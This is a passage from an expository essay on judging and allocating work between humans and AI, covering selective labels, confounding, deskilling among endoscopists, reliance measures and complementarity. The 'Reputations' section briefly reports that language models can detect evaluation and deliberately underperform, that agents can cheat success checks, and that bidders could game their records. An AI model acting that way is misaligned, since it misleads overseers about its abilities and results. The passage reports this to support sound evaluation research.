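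An uneven mix of cases can also hide part of a difference. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera. In the first two of the trial's three phases, the less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 35.6% of patients, and the experienced doctors in 27.5%. But a quarter of the less experienced doctors' patients had inflammatory bowel disease, compared with 8% of the experienced doctors' patients. Doctors found such polyps in only 16% of patients with that disease, compared with 56% of patients being monitored because of earlier polyps or cancer. If the less experienced doctors had seen the experienced doctors' mix of patients and kept their own detection rate for each reason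 for referral, they would have found polyps in about 38%, making the gap nearer 10 points than 8. The gap may not reflect skill. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that newer doctors overestimate the size of polyps, though they may also look more carefully.

### Outcomes that exist only for some decisions

A hospital often learns whether a patient had cancer only if somebody found the scan suspicious enough to order a biopsy. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. A label is the true answer attached to a case. The paper's example is bail, where unless the judge releases a defendant, the court doesn't find out whether they would fail to return.

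The gaps in the record are uneven. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its decisions on small loans. The company could easily use repayment records to check whether the software was right to refuse loans that officers had approved. Loans that officers had refused had no repayment records, so the company couldn't easily check whether the software was right to approve them.

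Weighting often fails to correct the distortion caused by past assignments. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections for biased samples may not work even if the record contains everything the decision-makers knew. If every clinician sends a certain kind of patient home, overlap fails and no weight can supply the missing outcomes. They propose using the consistency of the experts' decisions to fill such gaps. This works if the experts are right, but it also records any mistake they share as a true outcome.

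*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) offers a remedy that leaves a human in charge of every case and randomizes only whether the human sees the AI's advice. Suppose the hospital does this for 2,000 patients, and that biopsies are always right.

| Per 1,000 patients | Clinician alone | Clinician with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies that found cancer | 100 | 110 |
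| Biopsies that found none | 200 | 140 |
| Patients sent home without a biopsy | 700 | 750 |

With advice, clinicians ordered 60 fewer unnecessary biopsies. Nobody knows how many cancers either group missed, but because of the coin toss, the two groups should contain about the same number of cancers. Finding 10 more with advice therefore means missing about 10 fewer, so the advice prevented about 70 errors per 1,000 patients.

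The trial provides less information about the model alone. Suppose the model would have ordered biopsies for 40 patients whom the unaided clinicians sent home. On these patients, the model would have made 40 fewer errors than the clinicians if all 40 had cancer and 40 more if none did, a range of 80 errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by combining outcomes from both groups, and D'Amour notes that narrowing them further requires extra assumptions about how the humans decide.

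They tried the method in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a bail hearing either releases an arrested person on a signature or requires cash bail. In randomly chosen hearings, the judge saw a recommendation based on the person's age and criminal history. Seeing the recommendations did not change the judge's error rate. On their own, the recommendations would have been worse than the judge at predicting who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mainly because they called for cash bail for too many people who would have done neither. The study could show this partly because the recommendations were stricter than the judge. Without seeing them, the judge disagreed with them in 284 of 943 cases. In 195 of those, the judge released someone for whom the recommendation was cash bail, so the study could observe what that person did after release.

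The method assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the human's decision. An arrested person who learned of a bad risk score might behave differently because of it.

Largely random assignment of cases to judges can partly replace a designed experiment. Lenient judges release people whom stricter judges would have held, and researchers can extrapolate from the outcomes of those released, though least reliably to people whom even the most lenient judge would hold. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed quasi-experimental methods for bail decisions and found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This seems to conflict with the Wisconsin result, but the courts were different, and Angelova and colleagues evaluated overrides while Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated all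 decisions. Neither result necessarily applies to a hospital's staff.

### Decisions that change the outcome

Some decisions also change the outcome used to judge them. If a surgeon predicts that a patient will die without an operation, then operates and saves the patient, a simple record of predictions and outcomes counts the prediction as wrong.

Alur and colleagues' test for human expertise, which swaps decisions between matching patients, assumes that decisions do not affect the outcome. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted it to college advising, where changing the outcome is the purpose. Their data cover 1,037 students at Georgia State University, one of eleven institutions in a randomised trial. About half were assigned to intensive advising from specially trained advisers, who also had software that flagged students at risk. These students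 had better grades after four years and a 7% higher graduation rate after six. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the programme helped there, although the trial found no significant benefit at any of the other ten institutions. The trial does not separate the effect of the advisers' judgment from that of the software.

Schechtman and colleagues looked for that judgment in the advisers' logs of 5,269 meetings. They call an action *expertly targeted* if it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and it helps more when that information is true of the student. They prove that the recorded features, actions and outcomes alone can never establish that an action meets all three conditions.

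Good and bad advice can leave the same record. Suppose advisers counsel 100 of 1,000 students with identical records, and 60 of the 100 pass, compared with 765 (85%) of the other 900. Perhaps the 100 had family emergencies and only 40 of them would have passed without advice, so the advisers saved 20 students. Or perhaps the advisers picked the 100 at random, 85 of them would have passed anyway, and bad advice made 25 of them fail.

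The data can show only that an action and an outcome are related in a way that the algorithm's information doesn't explain. Five kinds of intervention passed this test, and Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two in three interventions were plausibly expertly targeted. But harmful advice could pass the test too. The advisers could log 20 kinds of intervention, and testing each against both grades and staying enrolled would produce about two positive results by chance. The advisers' written comments describe money troubles and personal circumstances, so they seem to be better evidence that the advisers used private information. To find out whether a kind of help works, the university would have to randomize it among students who advisers think need it, and some of those students would then go without it.

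### Reasons that nobody recorded

The person who sorts a hospital's scans may notice something the record leaves out. Suppose the clinician and the model are each right on 80% of unusual scans that are clear and 50% of those that are blurred. The sorter sends most of the blurred ones to the clinician but records each scan only as "unusual".

| | Clinician | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images (not recorded) | 80 right of 100 | 320 right of 400 |
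| Blurred images (not recorded) | 200 right of 400 | 50 right of 100 |
| Unusual scans, as recorded | 280 right of 500 (56%) | 370 right of 500 (74%) |

The controller has only the bottom row. Each party got half of the unusual scans, so weighting counts every outcome twice and leaves the false 18-point gap unchanged. If the record also showed which scans were blurred, the clinician's blurred scans would count 1.25 times and the clear ones 5 times. The model's weights would be the reverse, and both parties would come out at 65%.

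This problem is called *hidden confounding*, which means that something outside the record affects both who gets a case and how it turns out. Collecting more cases of the same kind would only make the controller more confident in the same wrong answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses a similar problem with missing outcomes, where a judge, for example, decides partly on information that an algorithm never gets. The paper gives exact estimates only if outcomes are missing at random among cases with the same recorded features and there is enough overlap. Otherwise it gives ranges, and only for some ways of scoring errors.

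The hospital could ask the sorter to write down reasons, which would help with blur but not with a hunch that the sorter cannot put into words. Random assignment deals with both, because it does not depend on anything about the scan or the sorter's judgment, and the controller knows the true probability, having set it. Randomizing only some of the scans is enough, but it is slow and, like any exploration, sends some patients to the weaker party. If the hospital randomizes one unusual scan in ten, it needs 18,000 unusual scans to collect the 900 outcomes per party needed to detect a gap of 5 points.

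A less demanding option is to collect *silent parallel answers*. The model reads every scan, including those that go to the clinician, and the hospital keeps the model's answers hidden until the case is over. On the clinician's 500 unusual scans above, the model would also have been right on about 280. The false gap disappears because both have read the same images, however the sorter chose them.

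People are harder to compare in this way. D'Amour points out that software can answer old cases again, but nobody can observe how a loan officer who had AI assistance would have decided the same application without it. The clinician could read the model's scans too, but that would take up the time the model was supposed to save, and a clinician who knows that an answer won't count may be less careful. If only the model answers silently, the two can therefore be compared fairly only on scans that went to the clinician. The comparison also requires a true answer for each scan. If only the clinician's decisions lead to biopsies, the problem of selective labels returns, and the hospital never learns whether the model was right about patients the clinician sent home.

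### Assignments that change competence

In the examples so far, each party's reliability stayed the same and only the record was wrong. But people who hand over a task get less practice at it and may also stop paying close attention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the AI was used, so the doctors still did some without it. The main comparison uses only unaided examinations, 795 from the three months before the AI arrived and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they found at least one of a type of growth that can become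 cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the estimated effect.

If the fall is real, it also distorts comparisons between doctors with and without AI. Before the AI arrived, the doctors' detection rate was 28.4%. In the months afterwards, it was 22.4% without the AI and 25.3% with it. The rate with AI does not differ significantly from either of the other two, but a controller that compared only current results would favour the AI and assign it more examinations, leaving the doctors with even less practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomized trials.

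Critics doubt that AI caused the fall. The centres did more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, counting those with AI) because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have tired the doctors. Osmani also asks whether people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, or had only changed their habits.

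A hidden change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them. In the Norwegian trial, doctors found polyps about 27 percentage points more often in surveillance patients than in patients with symptoms. To lower the overall rate by 6 points, patients with symptoms would have to replace surveillance patients in 22% of all cases, or about 60% of those with no recorded reason. That seems too many, though people from a waiting list may differ in other ways.

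The fall was also larger for the five women doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than for the 14 men (from 25.2% to 22.4%). An unusually good first period for a few doctors could explain part of this. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare to be sure.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept the fall but interpret it as a reallocation of skill. Doctors who can rely on AI to point out polyps may practise finding them less and attend more to the rest of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing, working poorly or misleading. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors call their work "hypothesis-generating" and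 ask for better trials.

Pedersen and colleagues ran one such test, though it was not randomized. Their Norwegian doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Between the first and last phases, the experienced doctors' detection rate went from 28.3% to 27.2% and the less experienced doctors' from 31.9% to 36.3%, neither a significant change. The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so a temporary loss of skill could explain both results. The estimated ranges for experienced doctors also overlap, with the odds of detection falling by 11% to 47% in Poland and changing by between a 24% fall and a 12% rise in Norway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only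 one study, the Polish one.

Reduced effort could produce the same pattern without any loss of skill. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites two studies in which people tried less hard when an AI's predictions were confident. *Who Should Do What?*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, models this with a coordinator who gives each task to the AI, to a human, or to the AI with a human reviewer. The human dislikes effort and adjusts it to the AI's accuracy. The paper looks for stable arrangements, in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy.

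An invented example shows how such a reviewer can mislead a controller. Suppose the reviewer loses 100 points for each error that gets through and 4 points for each answer they check, and a check catches 80% of errors. Checking is then worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above 5%. If the AI is right 94% of the time, the reviewer checks everything and the pair is right 98.8% of the time. If an update makes the AI right 96% of the time, the reviewer stops checking and the pair's accuracy drops to 96%. In the record, the reviewer then appears to have become useless, although they could still catch 80% of errors by checking.

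Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. This should at least reveal a loss, and may prevent one. But reliably detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in a single doctor would take about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged about 40 in each period, so a hospital can monitor its staff as a group but will usually miss a decline in one person.

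### Reputations

These distortions worsen when a controller relies on a single score for each party, and when the parties can influence which cases they get. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider how AI agents might hand tasks to one another and to people on a large scale. They doubt that a central register of each party's skills, past activity and completion rate would scale, and prefer markets in which parties bid for tasks and show digital certificates of their skills.

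Bidding lets parties choose their own cases, so a party could create a Simpson's reversal on purpose. In the hospital's first table, the model had the better total because it got mostly routine scans. An agent that bid only for easy tasks could build a similar record and use it to win a hard one. Stratifying by difficulty would expose this if someone other than the bidder recorded how hard each task was. An agent with a bad record might also return under a new name, unless the market ties each record to a fixed identity.

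Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that advanced language models can detect when they are being evaluated and can deliberately underperform or otherwise adjust their behaviour. A record built from tests may then be a poor guide to how a model behaves at work. Agents can also cheat the check that decides whether a task succeeded. Tomašev and colleagues add that incompetence is hard to tell from malice when a chain of agents is opaque, and they want records that let an auditor trace each success or failure to whoever caused it.

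They also argue that a controller has to consider a party's present state as well as its reputation, including its workload and how full its working memory is. Sosa would call this the party's shape. They suggest that the controller's objectives might also include preserving human skill. A hospital that did this would sometimes give a clinician a scan that the model reads slightly better, and would count the clinician's practice as part of the return.

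## What a joint decision reveals about each party

If a clinician and a model work on the same scan, the hospital may record only the final diagnosis. Suppose that this is the clinician's own answer with probability w and the model's answer otherwise, and that who prevails has nothing to do with who is right. If the clinician alone would be right with probability h and the model with probability m, then

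accuracy of the pair = w × h + (1 − w) × m

If the clinician is right 90% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time and w is 1/2, the pair is right 75% of the time. The pair would also be right 75% of the time if the two accuracies were swapped, or if each party were right 75% of the time. One equation cannot determine three unknowns (the two accuracies and w), so a longer record would make the hospital more certain of the 75% without showing how accurate each party is. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. It matters when the controller wants to give a scan to only one of them.

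A known change in w would help identify the better reader. Suppose in another month the clinician has the last word on three quarters of the scans. The pair would then be right 82.5% of the time if the clinician is the better reader, 67.5% if the model is, and still 75% if they are equal. But hospitals rarely know w, and whatever changed it, such as the clinician's growing confidence, may have changed the clinician's accuracy too.

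In practice, who prevails usually depends partly on who seems right, which allows even more possibilities. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and whose advice people follow 66.7% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3%, if they override only right advice, to 100%, if they override only wrong advice. If they followed 90% of the advice, it could still be anywhere from about 57% to 77%.

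### What separate first answers add

The hospital learns much more if the clinician and the model each commit to an answer before either one's answer can influence the other's. Every scan then falls into one of four cells. If their errors are independent, the three pairs that all scored 75% look like this:

| | Clinician 90%, model 60% | Clinician 60%, model 90% | Both 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 54% | 54% | 56.25% |
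| Only the clinician right | 36% | 6% | 18.75% |
| Only the model right | 6% | 36% | 18.75% |
| Neither right | 4% | 4% | 6.25% |
| Right with perfect selection | 96% | 96% | 93.75% |

Perfect selection means choosing the right answer whenever at least one party has it. With the 90% clinician and the 60% model, it would be 6 points more accurate than the clinician alone.

The hospital should count the scans in each cell instead of multiplying the two success rates, because errors often overlap. If the 60% model is right only on scans that the 90% clinician also gets right, perfect selection between them gives 90%. If the two never err on the same scan, it gives 100%. Scans that are hard for everyone push the result towards 90%.

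When a pair answers a yes-or-no question and keeps the answers it agrees on, its accuracy can change only where the first answers differ. For the 90% clinician and the 60% model, that is 42% of scans. Settling those by coin toss gives 54% + 21%, or the 75% we started with. Only the clinician is right on six of these scans for every one where only the model is. So a clinician who abandons more than a sixth of their right answers on these scans will do worse than with no advice, even after accepting every useful correction.

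The cells still don't determine how much credit each party deserves when both are right, a question that methods such as Shapley values address.

### Expecting advice

A clinician who knows that a second opinion is coming may try less hard than when working alone, so their first answer may not show what they can do without help.

There is little direct evidence on what a joint decision reveals about each party. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments that come close to providing it. People who could consult a language model almost never declined to answer, although its advice was usually wrong, so they answered more questions and got fewer right. Paying them for accuracy helped, but they still declined far less often than people without access. Access to advice can therefore change whether a person answers at all. However, participants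 did not give a separate answer before receiving the advice.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested whether people reject an AI's recommendations because of how accepting them would look. The experiment varied people's concern for their image, which had no significant effect on the accuracy or speed of their first answers. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment did not vary whether people expected advice.

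If clinicians make less effort when they expect advice, the advice would look more helpful than it is. Suppose a clinician working alone is right 90% of the time, but when expecting advice is right only 80% of the time in first answers and 88% in final answers. The recorded gain from advice would be 8 points, even though the final answers are 2 points less accurate than the clinician's answers when working alone. The hospital could check for this by choosing some scans at random and telling the clinician beforehand that no advice will follow. About 200 scans of each kind would be enough to detect a drop from 90% to 80%.

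Many systems never ask for the person's own answer first. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that people often see the AI's recommendation immediately, especially in AI-assisted data labeling. The record then has only the model's answer and the final one, so nobody can fill in the four cells.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose the 90% clinician and the 60% model each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 scans, and the clinician sees the model's answer before making a final decision. They disagree at first on 42 scans (all counts here are invented). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes of such a disagreement.

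| First answers | The clinician then | Scans | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clinician right | keeps the answer | 30 | Correct self-reliance |
| Only the clinician right | switches | 6 | Over-reliance |
| Only the model right | switches | 3 | Correct AI reliance |
| Only the model right | keeps the answer | 3 | Incorrect self-reliance |

*Relative self-reliance* is how often the clinician keeps a correct first answer when the model's advice is wrong, here 30 of 36 cases, or 83%. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the clinician switches from a wrong first answer to the model's advice when that advice is correct, here 3 of 6 cases, or 50%. When the clinician's first answer matches the model's, nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the model.

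*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses two simpler measures. The *switch fraction* is how often people adopt the advice after initially disagreeing with it, here 9 of 42 cases, or 21%. The *agreement fraction* is how often the final answer matches the advice, here 67 of 100 cases. But in 58 of those 67, the person's initial answer already matched the advice, so they would have agreed without receiving it. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that agreement alone does not show how the advice affected anyone.

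These measures all differ from accuracy. This clinician has some ability to tell good advice from bad, because the rates of keeping right answers and accepting right corrections add up to 133%. For someone who switched on a random 21% of disagreements, the two rates would be 79% and 21%, which add up to 100%. Yet the clinician ends up right on 87 scans, three fewer than without advice, because there were many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

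*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) shows that two people can use advice equally well and still differ widely in accuracy. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, and the AI that advises them is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations are so easy to check that both always know when it is right. They follow it then and otherwise decide for themselves, so Avery is right on 10% + 0.9 × 80%, or 82%, and Blake on 10% + 0.9 × 50%, or 55%. The 27-point gap comes entirely from the difference in their accuracy without the AI. A common definition of *appropriate reliance* is to match the AI when it is right and differ from it when it is wrong. With two possible answers, this is the same as accuracy, and *Does More Advice Help?* treats it that way. With 1,000, Blake can reject a wrong answer, pick another wrong one and still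 count as relying appropriately.

Under the same definition, a good decision can also count as inappropriate because of bad luck. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, but doing so counts as inappropriate on the rare occasion when the AI errs. Fok and Weld prefer a *strategy-graded* standard, under which a person should follow the AI when it is more likely to be right, given what the person knows at the time.

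Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn that standard into a calculation. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer given that the two first answers differ, and compare what people achieve with three other scores:

- the *baseline*, from always using the better party's answer;
- the *benchmark*, from an ideal decision-maker who picks the party more likely to be right on each case;
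- the *mis-reliant benchmark*, from an ideal decision-maker who has to choose the AI's answer as often as the real person did, but can pick the best cases for it.

In our example, the baseline is 90, and the benchmark would be 96 if the clinician had enough information to pick perfectly. An ideal decision-maker would switch on 6 scans. The clinician switched on 9 and got 87, while the best possible result with 9 switches is 93. So 3 of the 9 lost scans come from switching too often, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*, and 6 come from switching on the wrong scans, which they call *discrimination loss*. They divide each loss by the 6-point gap between the baseline and the benchmark, giving 50% and 100%. The total exceeds 100% because the clinician fell below the baseline.

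The two losses need different remedies. Telling clinicians how accurate the model is overall might fix the first. Fixing the second requires helping them recognize which scans the model is likely to get wrong. Guo and colleagues admit that a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's advice with the case, and others saw it only after making their own prediction. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. By Guo and colleagues' measures, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking people to predict first may therefore change how they use the advice.

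### One-way advice

In the best-known data of this kind, people got advice but could not question it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had online workers judge whether 50 book reviews or 50 beer reviews were positive, or answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. In earlier studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so it did best alone. Bansal and colleagues instead picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. For the reviews, they also paid bonuses that nobody could earn just by copying the AI.

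People who received the AI's advice did better on average than people alone or the AI alone. Adding explanations to the AI's displayed confidence did not significantly improve performance further. The explanations tended to make people accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, a paper from November, reanalyzed 65,840 answers from 1,621 of these workers:

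| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with advice | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Perfect selection | 96.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Share of the available gain | 38% | 36% | 21% |
| Effect of advice where the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Effect of advice where the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

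The available gain from a joint decision is the difference between the score of the better party alone and the score from following whichever party is right whenever at least one is. On book reviews, people with advice gained 3.5 of the 9.2 available points. On all 23 items that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people who had no advice.

Advice therefore helped because the AI was right often enough. If advice kept the same effects on items the AI got right and on items it got wrong, people would be less accurate on book reviews with advice than alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 63%. Those effects might change, since people may notice a worse AI and trust it less.

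Using the logic questions, Guo and colleagues found that people took the advice somewhat too often, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Nearly all the loss came from taking the advice on the wrong questions. Their main benchmark is generous because it assumes an ideal decision-maker could have known each question's outcome, but a coarser version led to the same conclusions.

Riedl and Weidmann add that people differed in how much they deferred to the AI. This variation was about half as large as the variation in their judgment on book reviews, and nearly as large on the other two tasks. This brings back the identification problem for each person. For example, one worker might be right on 95% of items when the AI is right and 50% when it is wrong, while another is right on 88% either way. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, both score about 88%. If the AI's accuracy dropped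 to 70%, the first worker would fall to 81.5% and the second would stay at 88%. A controller could tell them apart before such a drop by splitting their records according to whether the AI was right.

The advantage over the better party may also depend on the items chosen. Riedl and Weidmann treat the items as a sample of all similar items and estimate the advantage at 3.6 points for book reviews and 4.8 for beer reviews, with 95% ranges that both exclude zero. For the logic questions, they estimate 4.2 points, with a range from −2.1 to 9.9. Twenty questions, seven of which the AI got wrong, are too few to be sure that people with advice would beat the AI on new ones.

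### Working together in conversation

Riedl and Weidmann's main data come from ChatBench, a public data set in which 667 people gave 11,008 answers to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first answered three questions alone. They then answered nine while able to talk with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, two language models from 2024 that were assigned at random. Working alone, GPT-4o was right on 71% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 39%, while people were right 55.5% of the time.

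To separate what people can do alone from what they can do with help, Riedl and Weidmann extend the item response model so that each person has two abilities and each question two difficulties:

log-odds of a right answer alone = solo ability − difficulty alone

log-odds of a right answer with AI = collaborative ability − difficulty with AI

People gained an estimated 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The two models were 32 points apart when working alone, but only about six apart when working with a person. A model that fails most questions can evidently still help people, so a controller should not judge a model's value as an adviser from its solo score.

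A model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted unseen answers clearly better than one with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, which suggests that the people who do best alone are often not those who do best with AI. However, the correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability was estimated more precisely. Even in that group, at least 38% of the variation in collaborative ability was unrelated to solo ability. The two abilities therefore seem to differ, but probably by less than the 0.34 correlation implies.

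Weaker people gained more from AI, and the variance in ability was 59% smaller with AI than without it. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since someone who already gets most questions right has little room to improve. For a controller, success with AI is therefore weak evidence of what a person could do alone.

Riedl and Weidmann report findings about a population and make no claims about individuals. After three solo questions, the typical uncertainty about one person's ability (0.91 on the log-odds scale) was larger than the spread between people (0.85). To estimate a particular clinician's ability both alone and with the model, a hospital would need that clinician to read many scans each way.

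The gains could simply come from people copying right answers. Riedl and Weidmann offer several reasons to think that there was more to it:

- People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, by 0.80 in log-odds, enough to turn a 50% chance into 69%. On questions it could solve, the gain was 1.40.
- Some people gave a first answer before talking to the AI. On 1,395 occasions, that answer and the AI's usual performance on the question pointed different ways. The rate of keeping right answers and the rate of correcting wrong ones added up to 147%, well above the 100% expected from indiscriminate switching.
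- On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong alone, the pairs beat the more accurate partner by an estimated 4.6 points.

The last result suggests that a pair that can talk can do better than perfect selection, because the two can together reach an answer that neither would have found alone. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, advice never helped where the AI was wrong. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation makes the difference.

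This is plausible but not established, because the two experiments also differed in their tasks, their AI systems, and what counted as the AI being wrong. The AI that judged reviews showed everyone the same wrong answer. In the conversations, a question counted as unsolvable if the AI alone got it right no more than half the time, so the AI might still have given some people the right answer. A cleaner test would give everyone the same questions and the same model, and randomize only whether they could reply to it.

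Working with AI also did some harm. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people went from right to wrong on 8.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama, and from wrong to right on 29% and 25%. With GPT-4o, 5.6 of the 8.6 points came from questions the AI tended to get right, so a controller that blamed every such error on bad advice would be wrong more often than not.

All participants worked alone before they worked with AI, so practice might explain some of the gain. To check, Riedl and Weidmann used a group that answered a second set of questions alone before getting help. This group did slightly worse on the second set, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. If participants knew that help was coming, they may also have made less effort, the same concern that applies to first answers.

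Riedl and Weidmann also had a language model score people's messages for *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what someone else knows. People who took more account of what the AI knew or lacked did better with it. Riedl and Weidmann write that these people did no better alone, but the estimate for solo work was also positive, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers also did not assign anyone to think about the AI's knowledge, so the study cannot show that doing so improves results.

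Current models would probably answer nearly all of these questions by themselves, leaving people little to add. We can therefore infer little from the estimates of 16 and 24 points about what a person would gain from a 2026 model on harder work. The method of estimating two abilities should be easier to apply to such models and tasks.

### The pair as the unit

Perhaps the hospital doesn't need to judge the parties separately. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply reliabilism to a human and an AI working together under fixed rules. They treat the interaction as a single process, and argue that a patient is justified in accepting its result if the process is reliable for that task, even if the patient doesn't know who contributed what.

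On this view, *complementarity*, meaning that the pair beats both of its members, is evidence that the process is reliable. A process can be reliable without it, because nobody can beat a perfect model, and always deferring to one would be very reliable. A pair can also show complementarity and still be unreliable, for example if it is right 45% of the time and its members are right 40% and 35% of the time. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also want evidence that the task is well defined, that staff have the right training and that someone monitors the results. Asking for more evidence seems wise, given that a meta-analysis of human–AI teams found no complementarity on average.

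They call complementarity efficient only if the reduction in error exceeds the cost of the interaction multiplied by a rate that the institution sets. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner called Clarice and a speaker-recognition tool usually agree, and working together improves only slightly on the better of the two. Each extra check takes time and has to stand up in court, so the laboratory doesn't pursue small gains. We use the same kind of reasoning in our definition of suitability.

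A controller can keep a separate record for "clinician with model" and treat the pair as a third option, as Sun and colleagues' router did with radiologists who could see the AI's output. The pair's own success rate is better evidence for that choice than any calculation from its members' separate rates, because it already reflects the effects of over-reliance, reduced effort and whatever the two achieve by talking.

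The approach works less well when the human or the AI changes. Ferrario and colleagues allow different qualified people to fill the human role in the same process. But if people differ in deference and collaborative ability as much as Riedl and Weidmann found, a record pooled over ten clinicians may be a poor guide to how well a particular clinician works with the AI. Ferrario and colleagues recognize that updates to the AI can also weaken the evidence, and recommend monitoring and revalidation.

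The hospital cannot tell from the pair's record how replacing the model would change the pair's accuracy. Suppose the pair is right 75% of the time, the new model is right 80% of the time, and each party still prevails on half the scans. If the clinician is right 90% of the time, the pair's accuracy will rise to 85%. If the clinician is right 75% of the time, it will rise only to 77.5%. If the clinician is right 60% of the time and the old model was right 90% of the time, the pair's accuracy will fall to 70%.

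The hospital needs to know how each party does alone even to establish complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues accept this, and say the hospital has to record both parties' predictions, the rules they worked under and the final answer. They respond to the objection that their theory doesn't assign credit by saying that many separate indicators, set out in a public checklist, can support trust in the process. That is a reasonable answer for the patient, who has to decide whether to accept a diagnosis. But the controller also has to decide who reads the scan when the model is down or the clinician is off duty, so it needs each party's separate answers.

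## Dividing credit among human, machine and circumstances

Separate answers from the clinician and the model show whether each was right, but not why. If the model misreads a scan because the scanner was faulty, the mistake is little evidence of how well it reads images from a working scanner.

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004), in *Trust Dynamics*, reject the idea that success always increases trust and failure always decreases it. They argue that whoever relies on a party has to work out what caused each outcome before updating their trust. On this view, a failure should lower trust in the party only to the extent that the party caused it.

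Bayesian updating can quantify this. The controller in the first section thought a new model was equally likely to be strong (right 90% of the time) or weak (right 60% of the time). Suppose that scanner faults spoil some images and that any model has a 50% chance of reading a spoiled image correctly.

| Chance that the image was spoiled | Chance that the model is strong after a wrong diagnosis | After a right one |
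|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

If the image was certainly spoiled, the controller learns nothing about the model from either result.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, separate trust in the party from trust in the conditions. Their measure multiplies three degrees of belief:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

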